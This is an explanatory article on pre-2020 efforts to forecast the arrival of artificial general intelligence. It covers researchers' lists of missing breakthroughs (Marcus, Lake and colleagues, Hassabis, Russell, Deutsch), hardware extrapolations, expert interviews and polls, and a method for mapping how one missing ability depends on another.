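# Forecasting AGI by Counting Missing Breakthroughs: Methods and Record Before 2020

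## What was being forecast, and what forecasters had to go on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have been guessing when it will arrive for about as long as there have been computers. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in the same year the statistician Irving John Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Simon's twenty years passed without machines that could do all human work. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the history of AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had failed so visibly.

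Forecasters did not always mean the same thing by AGI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described the goal as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do, which leaves open how many problems and which humans. Muehlhauser proposed a more precise definition: a machine that can do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He complained that few forecasts included a definition this exact. The choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

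### McCarthy's position

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would come. A few people expected to get there by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts, but he did not. He also did not think slow machines were the obstacle, since in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that a further thousandfold gain in speed would not be enough, and neither would bigger neural networks or more entries in Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. He wrote that human-level AI would take "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

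The argument behind this is that a program does well at a task when its designers understand what McCarthy called the intellectual mechanisms that the task requires. Where people still beat the computer, or where it needs enormous amounts of calculation to keep up with them, the designers have failed to understand something, and a faster computer at best hides the gap. McCarthy used chess as an example of a computer keeping up through calculation. A human player divides a position into parts and analyses them separately. The chess programs of the time treated the position as a whole and made up for the missing mechanism with more computation, many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. Dividing the position into parts matters more in Go, and programs played it very badly despite considerable effort.

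In these forecasts, a breakthrough (some writers say "insight") is a conceptual advance that more computing power alone would not supply. Such advances are harder to distinguish from gains in computing power than McCarthy's examples suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* traces deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to insights from the 1970s and 1980s that were only later combined with massive amounts of data and computing power. Muehlhauser asked how much of deep learning's recent progress was due to the algorithms and how much to the graphics processors that ran them. Anyone who counts breakthroughs has to decide whether to date deep learning from the idea or from the hardware that made it work, which came decades later.

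McCarthy's conclusion also goes further than his premise supports. If nobody knows what the missing idea is, nobody can schedule its discovery, but a forecaster can still attach probabilities to dates. Insurers can do this for house fires, without knowing which house will burn, because they have records of many fires. AI researchers have no record of other fields that set out to build a human-level mind and succeeded, so probabilities for AGI must come from some substitute. McCarthy's own "5 years" and "500 years" are a forecast of a sort, though a very wide one.

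Forecasters who accepted the premise and wanted a narrower forecast used three methods. Some listed the missing ideas and judged how long they would take. In Muehlhauser's example of this reasoning, human-level AI seems to need hierarchical planning, long-term memory, a union of logical reasoning with statistical learning and perhaps more. Researchers are close to none of these, the argument goes, so human-level AI must be at least twenty years away. He used such reasoning himself to predict that AGI would not come within ten years, but admitted that he had seen nobody support this kind of lower bound with much more than gut feeling. A list also supports a lower bound only if its items are necessary, and it is little help in estimating the latest plausible date, since it may be incomplete.

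Other forecasters modeled the arrival of unnamed ideas as a random process, which required them to guess how many ideas remained and how often they came. The last approach was to ask researchers what fraction of the way to human-level ability their subfield had covered in a given period, and to extrapolate from the answers. This method does not require anyone to name or count breakthroughs, but it assumes that researchers can judge how far away human-level ability is when no one has built a system that has it.

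### Rates, percentiles and the shape of a forecast

The arrival rate is the expected number of breakthroughs per year. A field that averages one every ten years has an arrival rate of 0.1. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. If AGI needs one more breakthrough, and breakthroughs come at a steady average rate, its hazard rate stays constant. If it needs five, the hazard rate starts close to zero, because five breakthroughs are very unlikely to arrive in a single year, and rises over time.

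A probabilistic forecast has no single date, so forecasters report a few points from it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median arrival date as the time at which there is a 50% chance that a milestone has been achieved, and the modal year as the single year in which it is most likely to arrive. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival. In his December 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland, one of the builders of the AI Futures Model, put the 10th percentile at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median alone does not show that his 10th percentile is only five years earlier, while his 90th is more than fifty years later.

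Forecasts based on the breakthrough view usually spread probability thinly over many decades or centuries, with no pronounced peak. By contrast, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009), a blog post by Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, concentrated probability in about two decades. It put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at about 2025 and the average date at 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036, or nearly 5% per year on average.

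Suppose that at the start of 2010 someone gave AGI a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, provided it had not already arrived. The most likely single year is then 2010, and each later year is slightly less likely than the one before. The cumulative chance reaches 10% in 2015, 50% in 2044 and 90% only around 2124. Legg's window from 2018 to 2036 holds about 27% of the probability, and about 58% falls after it. The probability is spread so widely that the most likely year is worthless as a summary. Muehlhauser's own estimate in 2016 was also wide. He put 70% on AGI arriving between 10 and 120 years later, and he described the estimate as unstable.

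Researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on Legg's post that anyone with 90% confidence in such a short window needs to explain why other well-informed people disagree. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power had roughly similar estimates, but acknowledged that this was quite likely a biased selection.

### The rival view: computing power sets the pace

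Legg's forecast belonged to a tradition that began with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his advisor, McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient and joked that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec instead estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected the falling price of computation to bring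 that much power to cheap machines in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Legg made similar extrapolations, and the AI Futures Project reports that both predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s.

Those who held the breakthrough view could accept these calculations and still deny that a date for sufficient hardware was a date for AGI. Moravec's answer was that ideas follow hardware, and that AI had stalled for thirty years because its researchers had only machines of about 1 MIPS. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned the evidence for this. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where Moravec saw progress keep pace with machine speed, such as chess and speech recognition, precisely because they thought processor speed limited those fields. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a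 program knew, where progress did not have to track hardware.

Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme scenarios but held that, at the time, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He illustrated this with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the cost of computation halves every year, and full AI requires 100 million MIPS. Closing the millionfold gap takes twenty doublings, or twenty years. If half the researchers were dismissed and the savings spent on machines for the rest, AI would arrive a year sooner, provided that 500 people could make all the necessary discoveries in nineteen years that 1,000 would have made in twenty. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trial-and-error steps needed, the cost of each, and how their number depended on the number of researchers. Forecasters who counted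 breakthroughs were trying to estimate quantities of this kind.

Muehlhauser, too, put very little weight on hardware extrapolation, because estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by many orders of magnitude and every adjustment for the difficulty of software that he had seen added to such a forecast seemed to rest on intuition. The two camps were closer than their dates suggest. By the end of 2009 Legg thought that computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, which was consistent with McCarthy's view. Legg nevertheless expected machine learning to produce a working substitute for the brain's cortex within about ten years, because of what he had learned from neuroscience and because faster machines were available for the search. A forecast is therefore flat because the forecaster has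 no view about how soon the missing ideas will be found, not simply because he believes ideas are missing.

### Who made the forecasts

Much of this work came from a small circle outside university computer science departments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compiled a dataset of past predictions. Muehlhauser directed MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy. Hanson, later at George Mason University, put the question about fractional progress to AI researchers he happened to meet. AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano published much of the forecasting research that Muehlhauser relied on, gathered surveys and historical data. The Median Group, a small research group, built an interactive model on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights.

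Open Philanthropy needed forecasts to decide how much to spend on the risks of AI. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

These people read and reused one another's work, and the forecasts they drew on also came from a narrow range of sources. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Agreement among such forecasters is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

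The year 2020 separates this work from what followed. OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. OpenAI then introduced GPT-3, which had much the same design as its predecessor but was more than a hundred times larger and could pick up many tasks from a few examples. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. Several later models built on her method.

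## Researchers' lists of missing breakthroughs

Between 2012 and 2019, several researchers who shared McCarthy's premise went further and published lists of what was missing. These lists are in effect expert testimony about the distance to human-level AI, and they are easier to judge when the researchers explain how they arrived at them. Some worked back from the failures of existing programs. Others asked what people can do that programs could not, or began with a theory of what a complete intelligence would contain and picked out the parts that nobody knew how to build.

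### Working back from failures

The longest list came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had criticized neural networks since the 1990s. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described ten concerns and concluded that reaching AGI would require combining deep learning with other techniques. Deep learning programs of the time mostly learned from large sets of examples to map inputs to outputs, such as pixels to the names of objects.

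His first complaint was that deep learning needed too many examples. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can use the word immediately. Deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or billions of examples. What it learned also transferred poorly to new situations. DeepMind had trained a network to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. In a widely shared video, the network was credited with realizing that it could tunnel through the wall in the game Breakout. But a later DeepMind system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Reading programs were also fragile. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages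 of a question-answering test, the mean accuracy of sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus was also concerned about structure and reasoning. Language programs treated a sentence as a string of words, whereas linguists see clauses nested inside clauses. A program that cannot distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving, and no deep learning system came close to human accuracy at inferences beyond what a text stated. Researchers also had no straightforward way to give a network knowledge they already had, such as Newton's laws. Marcus thought common sense was essentially outside the scope of deep learning. People know without any training that they can't make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as he knew nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. Networks also had no built-in way to represent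 causes. They could learn that taller children know more words, but could less easily represent that growing up causes both.

Marcus's remaining concerns were about relying on deep learning in practice. Networks were opaque even to the people who built them. They worked best in a stable world, and he expected those that predicted stock prices to fail as Google Flu Trends had when it missed the peak of the 2013 flu season. They were easy to fool, and one mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Engineers could not guarantee that a system that worked in one setting would work in another.

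Marcus was unsure how much opacity would matter in the long run, and human brains are opaque too. At least some of his ten items are therefore drawbacks of a tool rather than gaps that researchers must close to reach AGI. A list of this kind also includes only weaknesses that someone has noticed in the current technique.

### Working back from people

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) started from what cognitive scientists had learned about infants and adults. One of its examples was another Atari game, Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's original program had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games, but on Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead, it reached less than 10% of human performance. It had played for 924 hours, almost 500 times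 as long as the professional gamer used for comparison. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but the version that reached 83% still played little better than random after two hours of experience. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

Lake and colleagues attributed the gap to ingredients of human intelligence that most learning programs lacked. One is intuitive physics. At two months, infants already expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Researchers at Facebook had trained a network that matched people at judging whether real towers of blocks would fall, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn that one task for towers of two to four blocks. Another is intuitive psychology, the understanding that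 others have goals and beliefs. A beginner who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite infers that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

Compositionality is the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts, and causality means modeling how the things one observes came about. Lake and colleagues illustrated both with handwriting. People can learn an unfamiliar character from one example because they see it as a sequence of pen strokes, which they can vary and recombine. The best neural networks, after training on five alphabets, misclassified 23% of new characters, while people misclassified 4%. Some of the same researchers had written a program that modeled the strokes, and it performed at human level.

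Learning-to-learn means using earlier tasks to speed up later ones. A program that had already learned 13 Atari games could learn a new one faster, reaching scores in one or two million frames (roughly 5 to 9 hours of play) that might otherwise have taken four or five million (19 to 23 hours). People needed only minutes. The last ingredient is thinking fast enough to act. People combine quick habitual responses with slower planning, which, unlike habit, adapts at once to a new goal such as getting the lowest possible score.

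Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, looked to neuroscience for a similar agenda. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) discussed five areas where studying the brain could help close the gap with human-level intelligence. Four are abilities: an intuitive understanding of the physical world, efficient learning, transfer of knowledge to new domains, and imagination and planning. The fifth, "virtual brain analytics", is a research method that would use neuroscientists' tools to find out what a network is computing. Earlier in the paper, they also described continual learning as a significant challenge. A network learning a second task tends to overwrite the connections it used for the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

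Hassabis and colleagues again used the Atari program to introduce their discussion of planning, since it mostly reacted to what was on the screen. People simulate the future on several scales at once, considering the goal, the choices along the way and the small steps between them. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that the hardest challenge for AI might be to build an agent that plans in this hierarchical way, is truly creative and solves problems that defeat people. They were more optimistic than Marcus and cited early progress on nearly every item. One new algorithm reduced forgetting by slowing learning in the connections that mattered most to earlier tasks. Another kind of network transferred what it had learned with a simulated robot arm to a real one.

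AGI may not need every ingredient of human intelligence. Lake and colleagues considered it perfectly reasonable to do AI research without taking inspiration from human cognition, and wrote that their article had little relevance to such work. They cited a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. A forecaster who treats their ingredients as necessary for AGI claims more than they did.

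### Working back from a finished system

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote that textbook. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he called the agent, an entity that perceives and acts, the central technical concept in AI, and described reasoning, planning and learning as serving action. His list of missing breakthroughs seems to consist of the parts that such an agent still lacks. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) has a chapter on how AI might progress, and Russell named four major breakthroughs in an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*.

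Russell wrote that machines would have to understand language more than superficially, direct their own computation toward what is useful for the task, and accumulate concepts and theories instead of always learning from scratch. He considered reasoning and planning over long time scales the most important item. DeepMind's AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead in Go, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about muscle movements. People manage by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction, from tiny movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project or a career, and machines were mostly unable to create such levels.

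Russell rejected forecasts like Moravec's. He told Aventine that, crudely speaking, a faster machine just gives you the wrong answer faster, and he called it nonsense to extrapolate machine speeds to a date when computers would outstrip the whole human race. Still, he was willing to guess at some dates. He told the Carnegie Council (2020) that researchers had roughly figured out vision in the 2010s and would figure out language, though not perfectly, in the 2020s. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts that Russell once loosely estimated that superintelligent AI would arrive within his children's lifetime.

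Marcus also had a design in mind, which combined deep learning, which is good at perception, with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols and is good at inference and abstraction. Under this design, much of what is missing is a way to join two existing techniques. If a design is right, a list of missing breakthroughs drawn from it can be complete, unlike a list of failures.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object, but that the field had made no progress toward it in six decades. He started from a theory of knowledge in which people are unique because they create new explanations, through the process of conjecture and criticism that the philosopher Karl Popper described. In his view, nobody knew how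 people do this, and the problem belonged to philosophy, not to computer science or neuroscience. He thought programs that turned experiences and rewards into behavior were not even attempts to solve it.

Deutsch found it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He argued that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed to do so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This limits how much information separates the two species, but not how many ideas researchers lack. Even if apes have no general intelligence, as Deutsch held, human general intelligence may depend on mechanisms that apes share and that nobody understands.

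### The lists side by side

| Author | Year | Number of items | Items | Date estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | 2012 | 1 | A philosophical account of how minds create explanations | None |
| Lake and colleagues | 2016 | 6 | Intuitive physics; intuitive psychology; compositionality; causality; learning-to-learn; fast inference and planning | None |
| Hassabis and colleagues | 2017 | 5, or 6 with continual learning | Physical understanding; efficient learning; transfer; imagination and planning; virtual brain analytics | None |
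| Marcus | 2018 | 10 | Need for data; poor transfer; no hierarchical structure; weak open-ended inference; opacity; little use of prior knowledge; no grasp of causation; assumption of a stable world; untrustworthy answers; difficult engineering | None |
| Russell | 2019 | 4 | Understanding language; managing one's own computation; cumulative learning; long-range planning | Language in the 2020s; superintelligence within his children's lifetime |

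Every list except Deutsch's includes learning from few examples, if one counts Russell's complaint that machines always learn from scratch. Planning is nearly as common. Russell considered it the most important item, Hassabis and colleagues made it part of the item they considered hardest, and Marcus expected the lack of hierarchical structure to cause trouble with planning too. Common sense appears as intuitive physics in two lists and as open-ended inference and prior knowledge in Marcus's. Only Marcus and the team of Lake and colleagues listed causation by name. Two lists include the problem of understanding what happens inside a network. Intuitive psychology, managing one's own computation, continual learning and the assumption of a stable world are each an item on only one list.

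This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers drew on one another's work. Hassabis and colleagues took their example of efficient learning from Lake and colleagues. Marcus cited Lake and colleagues to support his complaint about data, and they had cited his earlier critiques. All three papers used DeepMind's Atari program as an example of what was lacking. Most of the researchers also had a stake in the solutions they proposed. Lake and colleagues had built the handwriting program, Marcus had argued for combining networks with symbols since 2001, and Hassabis ran a laboratory that took ideas from neuroscience. Their shared judgment that current programs learned too slowly rests on measurements that anyone could repeat, but their views on which ideas would fix this are closer to research proposals.

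### What counts as one breakthrough

The counts in the table depend heavily on how each author divided up the problem. Marcus traced many of his ten concerns to a single cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained simple networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers for training. The networks handled the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that networks could fill in the gaps between their training examples but could not generalize beyond the region those examples covered. He thought this explained their need for data, their vulnerability to fooling and their difficulties with transfer and open-ended inference.

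A reader could therefore count ten problems in his paper, or one large problem and a few smaller ones. Marcus later subtitled *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) "Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence". Lake and colleagues reduced their ingredients to three recommendations in their paper's summary. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley, where Russell teaches, also list four things still missing for general-purpose AI. Three of them match Russell's, but the fourth is integrating learning with knowledge, while his remaining item was managing one's own computation.

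The choice affects any forecast that assigns a time to each item. If researchers took ten years to solve each problem and worked on one at a time, ten problems would take a century, while one underlying problem would take a decade. If separate teams worked on all ten at once, the finish date would depend on the problem that took longest, and the number of problems would hardly matter.

Researchers' lists mostly name the failures of AI systems and the abilities that would remove them, rather than the causes of the failures or the ideas that would supply the abilities. Only the ideas are breakthroughs, and nobody can count them in advance. To get a number of breakthroughs from such a list, a forecaster has to assume that each ability needs its own new idea.

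Lake and colleagues took no position on whether their ingredients were innate, built in by engineers or learned from experience, so a system might gain one without any conceptual advance. A large network might, for example, learn intuitive physics from enough video. They knew that some researchers hoped far larger datasets and more computing power would produce this result. They thought the idea deserved further exploration but were not sure it was realistic, because training adjusts the strengths of connections within a fixed design, whereas evolution also searched through designs over millions of years. In machine learning, people did that part of the search. Those who counted breakthroughs and those who extrapolated computing power could therefore disagree about whether each item on the list required a breakthrough or only more data and computing power.

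### From a list to a date

Even when the count is agreed, the items differ greatly in size. Making a network less opaque is a smaller task than giving it hierarchical planning and true creativity, but each counts as one item. Some items also depend on others. Lake and colleagues thought programs might need compositional and causal representations before they could benefit fully from learning-to-learn, so those three items could take longer than three independent ones.

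Lists also leave things out. Lake and colleagues wrote that they "did not intend our list to be complete", and its largest omission was language. They argued that language builds on the abilities they had listed, so understanding those would make it easier to find what else language requires. They mentioned recursion and the ability to share intentions with others as possible additions. Because of such gaps, a list can support at most a lower bound like Muehlhauser's.

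The length of a researcher's list is also a poor guide to how long they expected AGI to take. Deutsch thought that one idea might be enough, but in a recorded talk with Clifford Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called AGI very hard and saw no sign that it was imminent. Russell thought four breakthroughs were needed, yet he guessed that superintelligence would come within his children's lifetime and warned that breakthroughs can happen overnight. The Berkeley slides give the date of general-purpose AI as "unpredictable".

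To turn a list into dates, a forecaster needs some record of how quickly researchers solve the problems on it. Marcus offered a small record of this kind. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning could not represent causal relationships, was likely to struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling", had no obvious way to make logical inferences and was far from integrating knowledge about what objects are for. Five years later he judged that many of these concerns remained valid, despite major advances in speech recognition, translation and board games.

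Hassabis and colleagues interpreted the same years differently. They described the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory, which learned to find the shortest route through a structure like a subway map and to solve a block-moving puzzle. Critics, including Marcus, had argued that such problems required manipulating symbols and were beyond neural networks. Each side was judging its own claims, and five years is too short a record to estimate how long the remaining items would take.

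### Whether anyone can check a list

The best argument for making lists is that others can use them to check whether the author was wrong. Almost no result could disprove McCarthy's statement that AI needed new fundamental ideas, since he did not say what the ideas would make possible. Lake and colleagues proposed, as tests, learning the game Frostbite as fast as a person does and learning new characters from one example. Marcus suggested that a program should answer open-ended questions about an arbitrary video, pass a school science test, carry over skills from one shooting game to another, or control a robot that assembles tents and IKEA shelves from instructions. If programs pass such tests decades before the author expected, or still fail them decades after, observers learn something about the author's judgment.

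But these tests check abilities, and a program can pass one without the idea that the test's author thought it needed. Better use of stored experience and other engineering raised the Atari program's score on Frostbite from under 10% of the professional's to 96%, without intuitive physics or psychology. A forecaster who had listed "human-level play at Frostbite" would have had to cross it off. Lake and colleagues could keep their challenge because it concerned the speed and flexibility of learning, and they had figures for the speed.

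Other items are harder to settle because they specify no test score that would count as success, which leaves room to deny that a system has met them. Russell asked for "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language. Lake and colleagues allowed that a network with enough training might approximate an infant's reasoning about other people, but doubted that this would resemble human understanding unless the concepts were "genuine".

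Lists from the period of large language models are about as long as the earlier ones and have the same difficulty. One forum post lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Four of these were already on the lists of 2016 to 2019 in some form, and reliability resembles Marcus's worries about trust and engineering. Learning from video is a new item, although Marcus had discussed, as a possible remedy, Yann LeCun's proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a film. The list leaves out language understanding, which Russell had named in 2019, as well as causal models and intuitive psychology.

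Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, was also concerned about reliability. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if language models disappointed economically, which he did not expect, the most likely reason would be that they were unreliable. He compared them to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but still had a long way to go before it was reliable.

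The forum post claimed that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems. It also rejected question-and-answer benchmarks as a measure of progress and preferred a qualitative reading of the research. With that approach, a skeptic and an enthusiast could look at the same results and disagree about whether a problem was still open. The post forecast that AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years, but said that beyond that it was impossible to say whether AGI was 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away.

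## Interviews, polls and roadmaps that counted the gaps

A list by one researcher reflects what that researcher works on. Several people tried to avoid this by asking many experts, in a workshop, in interviews or by questionnaire. Some asked what a human-level system must be able to do or what existing systems lacked, and others asked when one would arrive or whether existing methods would be enough.

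### A roadmap with no order

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to plan a route to human-level AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the result. The researchers took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who thought that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. They listed 14 areas of human competence, including perception, memory, planning, reasoning, social interaction and emotion, and described seven scenarios for testing a system. In one scenario the system must learn video games that its developers have never seen. In another, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes the householder a cup of coffee, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted any robot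 would ever do.

This inventory lists what people can do, without separating the abilities machines lacked from those they already had. Adams and colleagues called it intuitive rather than rigorous, and thought it was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. They still proposed to judge progress by it. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas in several scenarios, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% they would be almost at AGI.

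Fifty percent of the 14 areas is seven, but a design that handles seven areas well may not be extendable to the other seven. Adams and colleagues had adopted their requirements for AGI from John Laird and his co-author Wray, and they quoted the pair's warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements cannot necessarily be extended to meet the rest. The remaining seven areas might then require a fresh start and take far longer than the first seven.

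The group also declined to put the competencies in order. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement had to come before language and inference, while those who built systems on logic tended to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favored one camp. The resulting roadmap has a goal and many milestones, but no sequence that a forecaster could use to estimate how long reaching the goal would take.

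### Ford's question about dates

The journalist Martin Ford interviewed prominent AI researchers for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) and asked each of them for "a date when there would be at least a 50 percent probability" of AGI. In the survey chapter on the site of his publisher, Packt, he reported that 18 answered and five declined. Many pointed out that the path was highly uncertain and that nobody knew how many hurdles remained.

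The guesses ranged from Kurzweil's 2029 to 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks dismissed Kurzweil's date as nonsense and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by then, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reported an average of 2099. Without Brooks's guess, the average would still be about 2093. The three earliest guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038, and the other fifteen averaged about 2112.

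These 18 dates span 171 years and resemble the long, flat distribution that the breakthrough view tends to produce. But each date is one person's median, and Ford did not ask how sure anyone was, so the same answers could have come from 18 people who were each confident of their date or from 18 who had almost no idea. The remarks about unknown hurdles suggest that many were closer to having no idea.

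### Forty limitations

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked them what limited deep learning as a way to high-level machine intelligence, a lower bar than AGI that means AI matching an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. She left out dates because surveys of dates show that experts disagree but not why.

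The interviews yielded 40 limitations. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) later reprinted examples including causal reasoning, common sense and learning from little data, which all appear in the individual lists. The examples also include grammar, reading comprehension, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist, and conscious perception.

Cremer's total of 40 combines the lists from all 25 interviews, and another interview could only have raised it or left it unchanged. She also kept each expert's own terms, even where two of them might describe the same problem. The difference between her 40 and Russell's four therefore does not mean that her experts thought AGI was ten times as far away. Because she was collecting arguments rather than votes, her results do not show how many experts named each limitation or would have accepted the others' items.

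All 25 agreed that deep learning was useful but disagreed about how many of its limitations were serious and how hard they would be to overcome. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling up existing methods would be infeasible or inefficient. The optimists expected deep learning to acquire abilities such as grammar with more data and computing power, or considered those abilities unnecessary for intelligence. They found it plausible that researchers had already made all the foundational discoveries, in which case the number of missing breakthroughs would be zero despite the many current failures.

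Cremer traced much of the dispute to five open questions that both sides used to support their positions. Do neural networks form abstract concepts? Does their success on new test data justify optimism about how well they generalize? Can they build causal models of the world, and do they need to? Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough? Must a system learn by intervening in a real environment? She suggested that pessimists should set tasks that would change their minds if solved, and that optimists should try to solve them with deep learning. The count would then depend on experimental results rather than on how many experts she interviewed.

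### Mapping how one gap depends on another

Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, then treated the limitations as milestones that machine learning had to reach. In their method, experts list the milestones and draw an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a "canary", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, if it has many outgoing arrows or must be reached before an important later one. Progress on a canary is a warning that several other abilities may soon follow.

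To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map themselves and identified three candidates. One was the ability to form abstract, separable representations that a system can recombine. Another was the ability to use concepts that cannot be seen in a scene, such as number or intention. The last was flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, retrieve it, update it and use it for new tasks. They gave reasons for each arrow they drew to and from flexible memory.

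| Ability | Position on the map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compact representations | Before flexible memory | A system must compress rich input before it can store it efficiently |
| Reinterpreting old data | After | The system must retrieve what it stored and alter it |
| Learning from changing data | After | New input requires changes to earlier records |
| Continual learning | After | Learning over time also requires changes to earlier records |
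| Acting where rewards are rare and late | After | The system must remember which past actions led to which rewards |
| Reasoning by analogy | After | The system must recall earlier representations to compare them |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these seven abilities, including flexible memory, takes ten years once everything it depends on is in place. If none depended on another, seven teams could finish in ten years. With the dependencies on the map, they would need 30 years: ten for compact representations, then ten for flexible memory, then ten for the other five at the same time.

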